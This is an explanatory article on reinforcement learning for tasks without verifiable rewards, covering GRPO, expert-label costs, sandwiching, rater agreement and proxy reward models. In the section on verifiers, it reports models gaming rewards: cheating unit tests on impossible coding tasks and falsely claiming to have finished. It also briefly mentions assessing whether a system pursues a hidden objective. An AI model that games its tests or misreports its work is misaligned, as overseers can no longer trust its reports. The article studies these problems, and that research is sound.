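# Training language models on tasks without verifiable rewards when expert feedback is scarce

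## Verifiable tasks, fuzzy tasks and the cost of an expert judgement

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at particular tasks. The scores can come from a unit test for a programming exercise, which is a small program that runs the model's code and checks the result, or from a known answer for a mathematics problem. No such check exists for a short story or a research plan, and the people who can tell a good one from a poor one have time to read perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand, far fewer than a training run needs. Methods for training under this shortage try to make the most of a small number of expert judgements, usually by building a fast automatic score to use in place of the expert's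 and correcting it when it goes wrong.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, and each complete answer it produces during training a *rollout*.

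In a training step, the policy produces a group of rollouts for a prompt, and a grader gives each rollout a score, called the *reward*. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's *advantage*. Finally, the program adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

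Scoring each rollout against its own group is the idea behind GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used for all their training runs. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that groups with widely spread scores do not outweigh the others.

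Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The unit test runs the function on several lists and returns 1 if every result is right and 0 otherwise. The policy writes four programs. One is correct, and the other three fail on lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 for the correct program and −0.25 for each faulty one.

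Ye and Benton give a simple approximation of what the update then does. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy assigns to output *y* on prompt *x*, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step, then

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A(x, y)$$

With η at 0.1, the correct program becomes 7.5% more probable and each faulty program becomes 2.5% less probable. This approximation treats each rollout separately, but in a real model, changing the weights also changes the probability of similar outputs. That is why training is useful, because the policy may learn to handle even-length lists in programs it has not yet written.

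If all four programs had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the step would have changed nothing. A grader contributes to training only when it gives different scores to rollouts for the same prompt. This matters a good deal when the grader is a person giving an opinion on four similar stories, because they may rate them all the same.

A *verifiable reward* is a reward that comes from a mechanical check, such as a unit test. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has produced large gains in mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and code.

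### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), proposed in 2024 to arrange research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses his distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success that someone can verify, and experts reliably agree on what is correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent people may disagree about whether an output is good. Most tasks have elements of both. For example, a test can show whether the code for an experiment runs, but not whether the person who wrote it made good choices about what to measure and how to present it.

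People can judge some outputs reliably even when nobody can write down the criteria. For example, nobody can write a rule that settles whether a photograph contains a bus, yet almost everyone can tell by looking. So there are two questions to ask about any task: whether its criteria are clear, and whether people can judge the output reliably.

| Task | Are the criteria clear? | Is human judgement of the output reliable? |
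|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | Yes | Yes, and a program can replace it |
| Short story | No | Mostly, though tastes differ |
| Research plan | No | Disputed |
| Safety assessment of an advanced AI system | No | No, according to Bowkis and colleagues |

Mathematics belongs at the crisp end when there is a known answer to check against. Long proofs in ordinary prose are a harder case, and Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors current models make. They classify writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because human readers can give a reliable training signal. Ye and Benton call short-story writing highly subjective. Both views can be right, because two readers may disagree about which of two stories is better without readers as a whole tending to prefer the worse one.

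How well people can judge research plans is disputed. Ye and Benton treat plans for alignment experiments as something experts judge well but lack the time to judge often, whereas Bowkis and colleagues put many research tasks among those that people judge badly. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers for their preferences in *TASTE*, the researchers often disagreed about the same proposals. For now, there is no independent standard for checking such judgements, because human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on tasks of this kind.

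Bowkis and colleagues use "safety assessment" to mean an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Assessors have to infer this from tests that resemble the real situation, because they can't give the system a chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They also have to judge how closely each test resembles the real situation.

The literature uses the phrase "hard to supervise" for two different difficulties, which causes some confusion. Bowkis and colleagues reserve it for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Ye and Benton also use it for tasks on which good judgement exists but is too expensive to obtain at scale. The LessWrong essay *benchmarking real work* makes a different distinction, between tasks that are fuzzy because their goal is unclear and tasks that are fuzzy because it is hard to check whether a clear goal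 was met. A research plan is usually fuzzy in both ways. People disagree about which results are worth having, and even when they agree, they cannot tell whether the plan would deliver the result without carrying it out.

### What changes when an expert supplies the score

The grader in the training step above doesn't have to be a program. An expert could read the four rollouts and score each one. We call each such judgement an *expert label* and its score the *expert reward*. The arithmetic stays the same when an expert does the grading, but almost every other part of training gets worse.

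The unit test costs a fraction of a second of computing. The expert label costs minutes from someone whose time is in demand elsewhere.

The expert's label is also noisy, whereas a well-built test returns the same result each time. Ye and Benton used a large language model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert on short stories, and its independent grades on a single grading task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Suppose two stories have true merits of 62 and 58. If each grade carries random noise of 4.5 points, the difference between the two grades carries noise of about 6.4, and the grader will put the stories in the wrong order roughly one time in four. When that happens, training shifts probability from the better story to the worse. Averaging several grades helps, but halving the noise takes four grades per story, which quadruples the cost of grading.

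A policy can also raise some scores without doing the task any better. This is hard when outputs are compared with a known answer. It is easier when the score depends on a reader's impression, because anything that makes an output look good to the reader earns reward, even if it doesn't make the output better. In practice, most rollouts will be scored by a *proxy reward*, an automatic score built to resemble the expert's, and the policy can exploit any difference between the two.

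Tasks also differ in whether anyone discovers a wrong score. A faulty program that slipped past its test is likely to fail when somebody uses it, but an overpraised story causes no such failure. A research plan is eventually tested, but only after months of work. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note to his colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) treats feedback from outcomes as a property that some tasks have and others lack. He also asks whether a task offers such feedback *safely*. A safety assessment may not, since a mistake would be exposed by the very accident the assessment was meant to prevent.

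A laboratory that doubles its computing power can double both its rollouts and the automated tests that check them. This doesn't double the number of people who can judge research plans well, so experts see a smaller share of the outputs as training runs grow.

RLVR is less clean than this suggests, because verifiers can be incomplete too. If the test for the median function uses five fixed lists, a program that just stores the five answers will pass, and so will an otherwise sound program that crashes on an empty list, if none of the five is empty. Models do look for such gaps. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' documentation for coding tasks that were impossible to solve. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tasks are an extreme case because there is no honest way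 to pass, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary coding. But they do show that passing a test is evidence of correctness only for the cases the test covers.

A verifiable reward is therefore also a proxy, and the two kinds of training differ partly in degree. They still differ in how much work it takes to repair the proxy. An engineer who notices the stored answers can add randomly generated lists to the test in an afternoon, and the better test will score every later rollout at almost no expense. When a proxy for an expert's taste rewards the wrong thing, repairing it takes more of the expert's time.

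### The cost of grading a whole run

An experiment by Ye and Benton gives a sense of how much grading human experts would have to do without a proxy. Their expert was a language model, so they could have it score every rollout. Performance rose strongly over a run on the order of 100,000 graded outputs, after which the policy began to collapse into repetitive answers.

For the speed of a human expert, the schedule that Baig and colleagues set for their researchers gives a usable figure. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and then 60 minutes in discussion with a partner on a set of five prompts, with three research proposals per prompt. That is 150 minutes for 15 proposals, or 10 minutes each. At this rate:

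- 100,000 outputs take 1,000,000 minutes, which is about 16,700 hours.
- At 2,000 working hours a year, one expert would need a little over eight years.
- Ten experts who did nothing else would need about ten months.

Dropping the discussion cuts the time to 6 minutes per output and the total to 10,000 hours, which is still five working years. Having four people read each output, as Baig and colleagues did for reliability, raises the total to about 67,000 hours, or 33 working years. This covers only one run. Repeating the run with different settings would require new grades, because a new policy would be writing new outputs.

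The estimate is rough, and its weakest assumption is that the outputs are short. Ye and Benton's policies wrote stories and plans of about 1,000 words. If each output were a full research paper or a large change to a software system, and a proper review took two hours, the same run would need 200,000 hours, or a century of one person's work. Model outputs are getting longer and more complex, so the expert time needed per label is more likely to rise than to fall.

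By contrast, a thousand labels at 10 minutes each would take 167 hours, or about a month of one expert's time, and three thousand would take three months. An organisation could plausibly pay for that much time on a task it cared about, but the experts would then grade only one to three of every hundred outputs.

### Judging too rarely and judging wrongly

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a model that may be more capable than its supervisors. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that limited human time is a more central difficulty than the one much of this research starts from, in which a model does something too subtle for any human to understand. An AI system takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they cannot spend that long on each. Better techniques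 are therefore those that improve the quality of oversight for the same amount of human time.

In an example from the discussion beneath the essay, an AI system is told to fix a bug, writes code, runs some tests and submits the change. A reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole. The reviewer only needs to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. A competent engineer could probably judge that given a day, but will miss things with hundreds of changes waiting and five minutes for each.

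Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy for training them may be to collect far fewer labels than is customary and spend far more on each. He also distinguished low throughput, when the budget does not buy enough labels, from high latency, when labels arrive too late. Training of the kind described above has both problems. An expert who spends 10 minutes on each output needs 2 hours and 40 minutes to grade a group of 16 rollouts, and until the grades arrive, training must either pause or continue without them.

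Other experts may have all the time they want and still be wrong. A little statistics shows why this is a separate problem. Suppose that an expert's score equals the true merit of the output, plus a constant error *b* that all the experts share, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average over *n* independent scores is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More labels shrink the second term but not the first. Suppose σ is 4.5 points and every expert overrates plans that use a fashionable technique by 5 points. Averaging four scores reduces the noise to 2.25 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to less than half a point, but the 5-point bias remains. Training will then favour the technique, and every expert who checks the result will approve of it because they share the bias.

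When experts can judge a task well but are rarely available, it makes sense for researchers to get more out of each label and choose carefully what to have labelled. If experts cannot judge the task well, using their labels more efficiently still produces wrong answers, so researchers have turned to methods that try to improve the judgement itself, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post that classifies such tasks, wanted to separate those that are only expensive to verify from the rest, and expected AI systems to take them over much sooner.

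Perhaps the most useful point in Shlegeris's argument is that the boundary moves with the budget. Given only five minutes, a reviewer who would find the security hole in a day misses it every time, just as a reviewer who could never find it would. Cutting the minutes per label to get more labels can therefore ease the shortage of judgements but introduce a consistent error into them. The cost estimate, which allows 10 minutes per proposal, carries the same risk.

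### Sandwiching and the performance gap

An experimenter testing whether a method copes with weak or scarce supervision needs to know how good the outputs are, which that supervision does not reveal. Cotra (2021) proposed a solution, now known as *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end.

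*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) sets out the full design, with an illustration from Cotra. In the illustration, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with many outdated findings and uninformed social media posts. The aim is for people without medical training to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. In an inner loop, they would adjust the model until they were satisfied. Clinicians would then compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision. In an outer loop, the researchers would revise the technique and try again, until non-experts could use it successfully at the first attempt with no expert to correct them.

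Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One task used exam questions in specialised subjects from the benchmark MMLU. The other, from QuALITY, allowed five minutes per question about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. The evidence is thin because the study had only five participants per task and 100 questions, and on each task the researchers dropped one participant who did so well unaided that the premise of the experiment no longer held. The tasks are still instructive because they cover two limits on human judges, lack of knowledge in the exam questions and lack of time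 in the stories. Most educated adults could have answered the story questions after reading to the end.

Experiments on scarce expertise keep the original design, except that the experts also contribute during training, not only in the final evaluation. Ye and Benton use a strong language model as the expert. It provides labels during training, each of which is counted, and then evaluates the trained policy. The policy is a much weaker model, so the gap in ability resembles the one between a human specialist and the model they supervise. However, a single model judges more uniformly than a group of people, so the experiment is simpler than the situation it represents.

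The result needs a scale, and the usual one is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Ye and Benton adopted from earlier work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervisors. Let *R*₀ be the average expert reward of the policy before training, *R*_max the average after training directly on the expert's own scores, and *R*_method the average after training with the method under test. Then

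$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

A PGR of 0 means the method did not improve the policy, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as unlimited expert grading. A negative PGR means the method made the policy worse.

In Ye and Benton's short-story setting, direct training raised the expert reward by 39 points out of 100, so a method that raised it by 14 points would have a PGR of 14/39, or 36%. In their research-plan setting, direct training raised the reward by only 18 points, so the same 14-point gain would give a PGR of 78%. The same PGR can therefore represent different improvements on different tasks. A small gap also magnifies measurement errors, because one point of expert reward equals 2.6 percentage points of PGR on the stories and 5.6 on the plans. *R*_max also depends on when direct training is stopped, which Ye and Benton decided by hand when the policy's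 outputs became too repetitive.

Measuring *R*_max, in the denominator, also requires a full run of some 100,000 expert grades, which is infeasible when the experts are people. Researchers can therefore compute PGR in a sandwiched experiment, where a model plays the expert, but a team working with human specialists could tell only whether its policy had improved, not how much of the possible improvement it had missed.

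## What an expert judgement contains and how reliable it is

After reading two research plans, an expert can say which is better (a *pairwise preference*), score each one, write a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria that someone else can apply), or write a critique that explains what is wrong with each. Reading takes up much of her time whichever form of feedback she gives, so how much of her judgement reaches the policy depends largely on the form.

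### Four forms of label

| Form | Work for the expert | What the learner gets | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Read two outputs, pick one | Which is better | The size of the gap, the reasons, whether both are bad |
| Score | Read one output, place it on a scale | A number to compare with other outputs | The reasons; differences between strict and lenient raters blur it |
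| Rubric | Write out and weight the criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a model can extend to new outputs | Anything the expert cannot put into words |
| Written critique | Read, then explain | Where the fault lies and perhaps how to mend it | A number, which someone must derive from the text |

A pairwise preference holds at most one bit of information. The usual way to learn from preferences is to fit a score to each output so that higher-scoring outputs tend to win their comparisons, which takes many comparisons. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead asks people for feedback in ordinary language, because preferences carry so little information.

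A score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits, and only if raters use all five points equally often. When Baig and colleagues had safety researchers score proposals on such a scale, 72% of the 1,071 scores were a 2 or a 3. That lowers the maximum to about 1.9 bits, some of which is noise.

Scores also reflect the rater's severity as well as the output's quality. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), experts scored the same material 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than beginners on every measure, and a standard reliability statistic was close to zero. The paper argues that the raters still ranked the material similarly, since roughly three-quarters of their scores were within a point of each other. But that much agreement is easy to reach on a five-point scale when the average scores are all near 4, as they were for one of the two systems.

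In training, a reader's severity does no harm if the same person scores every rollout in a group, because subtracting the group's average removes it. If a strict reader scores two rollouts and a lenient reader scores the other two, the lenient reader's pair will get a higher advantage than its quality justifies.

It is less clear whether experts judge better by comparing responses or by scoring them. *DARC* (2026) converted one set of human ratings into wins, ties and losses and reached much the same conclusions as with the raw ratings. But the conversion can't show how people would have answered if asked to compare. In *AIR* (2025), models trained on scores given to one response at a time did better than models trained on comparisons, but the annotators were language models.

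A rubric can show which parts of a verdict are reliable. In *MATRI* (2026), three experts rated a maternal-health assistant's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for quality of communication. Agreement between two judge models (language models that grade outputs) varied similarly in *WHBench* (2026), from 0.64 on whether an answer followed instructions to 0.15 on whether it was equitable, with 0.24 on the overall verdict. Concrete criteria are easier to agree on, so rubric writers are tempted to leave out vaguer ones even when those matter more.

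Written feedback can take only a little more time to collect than a preference. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted passages, and the model was trained on versions of a response before and after revision. This took 9% more annotation time than plain preferences and raised the trained model's Elo rating, a measure of how often it wins comparisons, from 1612 to 1634. The gain was also small, since a 22-point gap means winning about 53% of the time.

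Researchers can also collect several forms of judgement at once. Each annotation in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) contains a preference between two responses, yes-or-no labels for whether each response leaks private information or omits something the task needs, a description of what it leaked or omitted, and a rationale. A learner could not tell from the preference alone which of these faults decided it.

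### How far safety researchers agree

TASTE, the study that supplied the figure of 10 minutes per proposal, collected scores, rankings and comments together. Baig and colleagues published it in August 2026 through Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of selection, mostly automatic, left 135 proposals of about 250 words each, three for each of 45 questions.

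Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, each researcher scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and ranked them, with ties allowed. They also wrote comments and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

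Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judgements included | Agreement with held-out researchers |
|---|---|
| Any confidence, before discussion | 53% |
| Any confidence, after discussion | 49% |
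| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

The gain from discussion appeared only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, and the judgements as a whole did not improve. Averaging the scores that a confident researcher and their partner gave before talking yielded 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something that averaging does not. The evidence is limited, however, because the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, with a margin of some 12 points either way, and the 83% comes from only 18.

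For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They included pairs written for different questions and used each proposal at most ten times. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each from the held-out researchers who had read it. Comparing these scores gave the 77% agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% is probably lower partly because some comparisons used a strict scorer for one proposal and a lenient scorer for the other.

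Both figures come from clear cases. Four researchers each judged three proposals for each of 45 questions, which gives 540 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Only 19 of these passed the filters for confidence and score gap. The rest were close calls or comparisons on which the researcher was unsure. Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of comparison, between rollouts for the same prompt, so a judge model could match the benchmark perfectly and still be no use for ranking 16 competent plans for one question.

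Filtering also meant that the preferred answers reflected the taste of fewer researchers. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none.

### How well models predict the researchers' preferences

Baig and colleagues then asked 19 language models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. Only Fable 5 did clearly better than chance. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, but most of the other models did not improve.

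They traced part of the failure to two biases. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they, like the researchers, were told not to. This consideration drove 42% of the models' justifications when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, but a bias that is worst among answers to the same prompt would do the most damage in training.

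A further test suggests that the models had some relevant knowledge but did not use it. When asked separately which proposal was more novel, five models gave answers that correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but novelty was almost unrelated to the models' own overall choices.

The models and the researchers were not compared under quite the same conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Baig and colleagues' study objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. A co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter thought that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

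### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between experts is easy to measure, but a training run needs to know how often they are right. A simple model connects the two. Suppose that one of two outputs really is better, and that two raters each identify it with probability *p*, independently and whichever output it happens to be. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is

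$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two raters choose between two options, are equally accurate and make independent errors, an agreement rate of a implies that each is right with probability (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, assuming they do better than chance. At 68% agreement, each rater is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters is right about 90% of the time, since all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384. At 53% agreement, each rater is right about 62% of the time. A majority of three is then right only 68% of the time, and it would take roughly 25 raters to reach 90%.

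One comparison from a rater who is right 80% of the time carries about as much information as six from a rater who is right 62% of the time. But fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion in TASTE carried strong confidence, so keeping only those would discard enough labels to offset most of the gain in quality.

The assumption of two equally good raters does not hold for the 68%, because the held-out researchers did not have to be confident. If the raters are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, the relation becomes

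$$(2p-1)(2q-1) = 2a-1$$

Even if the confident researchers were always right, the others would have to be right 68% of the time to produce 68% agreement, which is more than the 62% implied by the unfiltered judgements. So unless the 68% figure is due to sampling error, the filter must have selected pairs that were easier for everyone, as well as researchers who knew more about them.

A shared bias, such as a preference for a fashionable technique, distorts the calculation more. Suppose it leads every rater to pick the worse plan in 20% of pairs, so that they agree on all of those pairs. If they are right 72% of the time on the rest, independently, their overall agreement is again 68%, so the agreement rate can't distinguish this panel from one without the bias. But each rater is now right only 58% of the time, not 80%, and a majority of three is right 65% of the time, not 90%.

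In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, two judge models from different developers agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension of quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The paper concludes that both models favoured polish over substance. Shared preferences can also raise agreement on human panels. The TASTE researchers came from two neighbouring organisations in one small field, so some of their agreement may reflect what people in that field currently admire.

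### What experts say and how they score

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking experts for their criteria helps a model learn their taste from few labels. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals based on patents. They also filled in a questionnaire on their background, their criteria for each of six dimensions, and their reasoning about some examples. The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's exact scores.

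Without any information about the expert, the model's accuracy ranged from 2% to 34% across the nine experts. Training it on an expert's past scores raised average accuracy from 16% to 33%. The researchers also tried model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, compared with editing in only the expert's background. When the researchers added the worked reasoning as well, accuracy was still lower for seven experts than with the background alone.

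Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, so written rules capture only part of it. They also note that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring and may have been rationalising. A third possibility is that editing weights is a poor way to convey a page of criteria to a small model. In TASTE, most models did better with the researchers' scoring guide in their prompt, with Fable 5 rising from 46% to 60%, which offers some support for this explanation. However, that guide existed before scoring began and every researcher followed it, whereas Lin and colleagues wanted to capture what made each expert different.

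Accuracy also varied by dimension, averaging 36% for technical validity and 33% for specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgements that innovativeness requires. They may be right, but guessing at random on a ten-point scale would match the expert 10% of the time, so a result of 4% suggests that the model's scores were consistently too high or too low. A model with that fault might still rank proposals well, which exact-match accuracy does not measure.

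### Weighting raters by estimated expertise

When raters differ in skill, a simple average gives the worst as much say as the best. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability during training, with no answer key. They assume that an annotator *i* either reports what the model would predict or guesses at random among *K* options:

$$P(\text{label}=y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

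Here *P*_θ(*y*) is the model's own probability for the label, and β, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's expertise. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Annotators whose labels fit the pattern the model is learning therefore get more weight than those whose labels look random.

Suppose there are four options and the model currently gives 40% to the label it has received. A label from an annotator with β of 0.9 affects the model 94% as strongly as it would in ordinary training, while the same label from an annotator with β of 0.1 affects it only 15% as strongly.

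The method works well when annotators differ a lot in quality. It raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment. It made no difference on a set labelled by trained raters of similar quality. The researchers had built the crowdworker pools from the most and least accurate annotators, which exaggerates the differences in quality. On one of the sets, majority voting did worse than training on all the labels unchanged, because the unreliable annotators could outvote the others.

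The method has several limitations for training on fuzzy tasks. It needs a fixed set of possible labels, so it cannot handle written critiques. It also works least well with two options, as in a pairwise preference. In one two-option test, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time an expertise estimate of 0.28, although it still ranked the annotators correctly. Every simulated panel included someone who was right 90% of the time, so the simulations do not test what happens when the whole panel shares an error. And since the method scores annotators by how well they fit the common pattern, it would probably give a low score to an expert with unusual but defensible taste.

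### Is disagreement noise or a difference in values?

Ghiasvand and colleagues treat disagreement as error around a correct answer, which is reasonable for many labels. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' quality ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, while the effect under study was 0.39 points. With that much noise, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. More raters, or more careful ones, would reduce the noise.

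By contrast, Lin and colleagues argue that experts on subjective tasks can apply different standards that are all reasonable, and that a system should represent the range of opinion instead of imitating one supposedly correct judge. A study of AI responses to mental-health questions, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), supports this view. Only about 27% of the variation in its three raters' scores reflected differences between the responses. The raters disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and the paper attributes their disagreement to different clinical frameworks. On some factors, responses that one rater scored high received low scores from the others, so an average would not represent any rater's opinion.

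The discussions recorded for TASTE suggest that both views are incomplete. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work together caused about a third, and conversation can fix these errors. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is a difference in values. The largest single cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In these cases one researcher is probably right and an experiment could show which, so the disagreement is neither noise nor a difference in values. For these disagreements, Baig and colleagues recommend giving experts only proposals in their own narrow area.

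Differences in values are harder to deal with because each rollout needs a single reward. Suppose one expert prizes novelty and gives a daring plan 5, while another prizes tractability and gives it 1. Both give a dull plan 3. Both plans average 3, so training on the average favours neither, even though one expert thinks the daring plan is excellent. Keeping the experts' scores separate preserves their disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose taste the policy should follow, or train a policy that can follow either on request.

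An expert's inconsistency is also easy to mistake for a stable preference. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. They do not say how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. But if experts drift this much, having each expert score twice would remove some of the apparent differences between them. Measuring this drift uses scarce labels on outputs that the expert has already judged.

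## Building a proxy reward from a few expert labels

When experts can grade only about one output in a hundred, a proxy reward has to score the rest. Because the policy changes as it trains, these include outputs unlike any the experts have read. To build the proxy, developers can either train a model on the expert labels or leave a judge model's weights unchanged and describe the experts' judgement in its prompt.

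### Learning a score from preferences

A *scalar reward model* reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a layer that gives one number. That number means nothing until the model has learned from expert preferences. The usual way to teach it is the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the formula behind Elo ratings. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for output *y* on prompt *x*, and the expert preferred *y*_w to *y*_l, then the predicted probability of that preference and the loss that training tries to reduce are

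$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)}} \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Suppose the expert prefers the first of two stories, but the reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.7. The formula gives her choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once they reach 1.2 and −0.3, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20.

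Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, and it doesn't affect the language model's training either, because the advantage subtracts the group's average. The size of the difference depends on how consistently experts choose. If they prefer one story to another in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the preferred story scores about 1.4 higher.

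A trained reward model takes little compute to run, since it reads each output once and generates no text. But it has to infer why one output was preferred. Two stories differ in length, layout, plot and many other ways, any of which could explain a single preference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Only a large and varied set of comparisons rules these out. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 from the policy, but the resulting reward model guided the policy no better. They point to other projects that succeeded with as many as 20 million samples, far more than any expert could provide.

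### Prompting a judge, with and without graded examples

A judge model needs fewer labels because it has already learned a good deal about stories and research plans. It needs none if the developer simply prompts it to rate an output from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the number and rescales it to a reward between 0 and 1. However, the judge's ratings may not match the expert's preferences. In TASTE, only one of 19 models predicted safety researchers' preferences clearly better than chance. Whole-number ratings are also coarse, so many rollouts tie.

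Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a more consistent error in how models judge academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they removed one section from each of a set of published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked a model judge which version was better, showing each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the model's section to the author's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it (Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 in each role). The researchers had picked high-quality papers, so a policy trained on these verdicts would probably learn to write worse.

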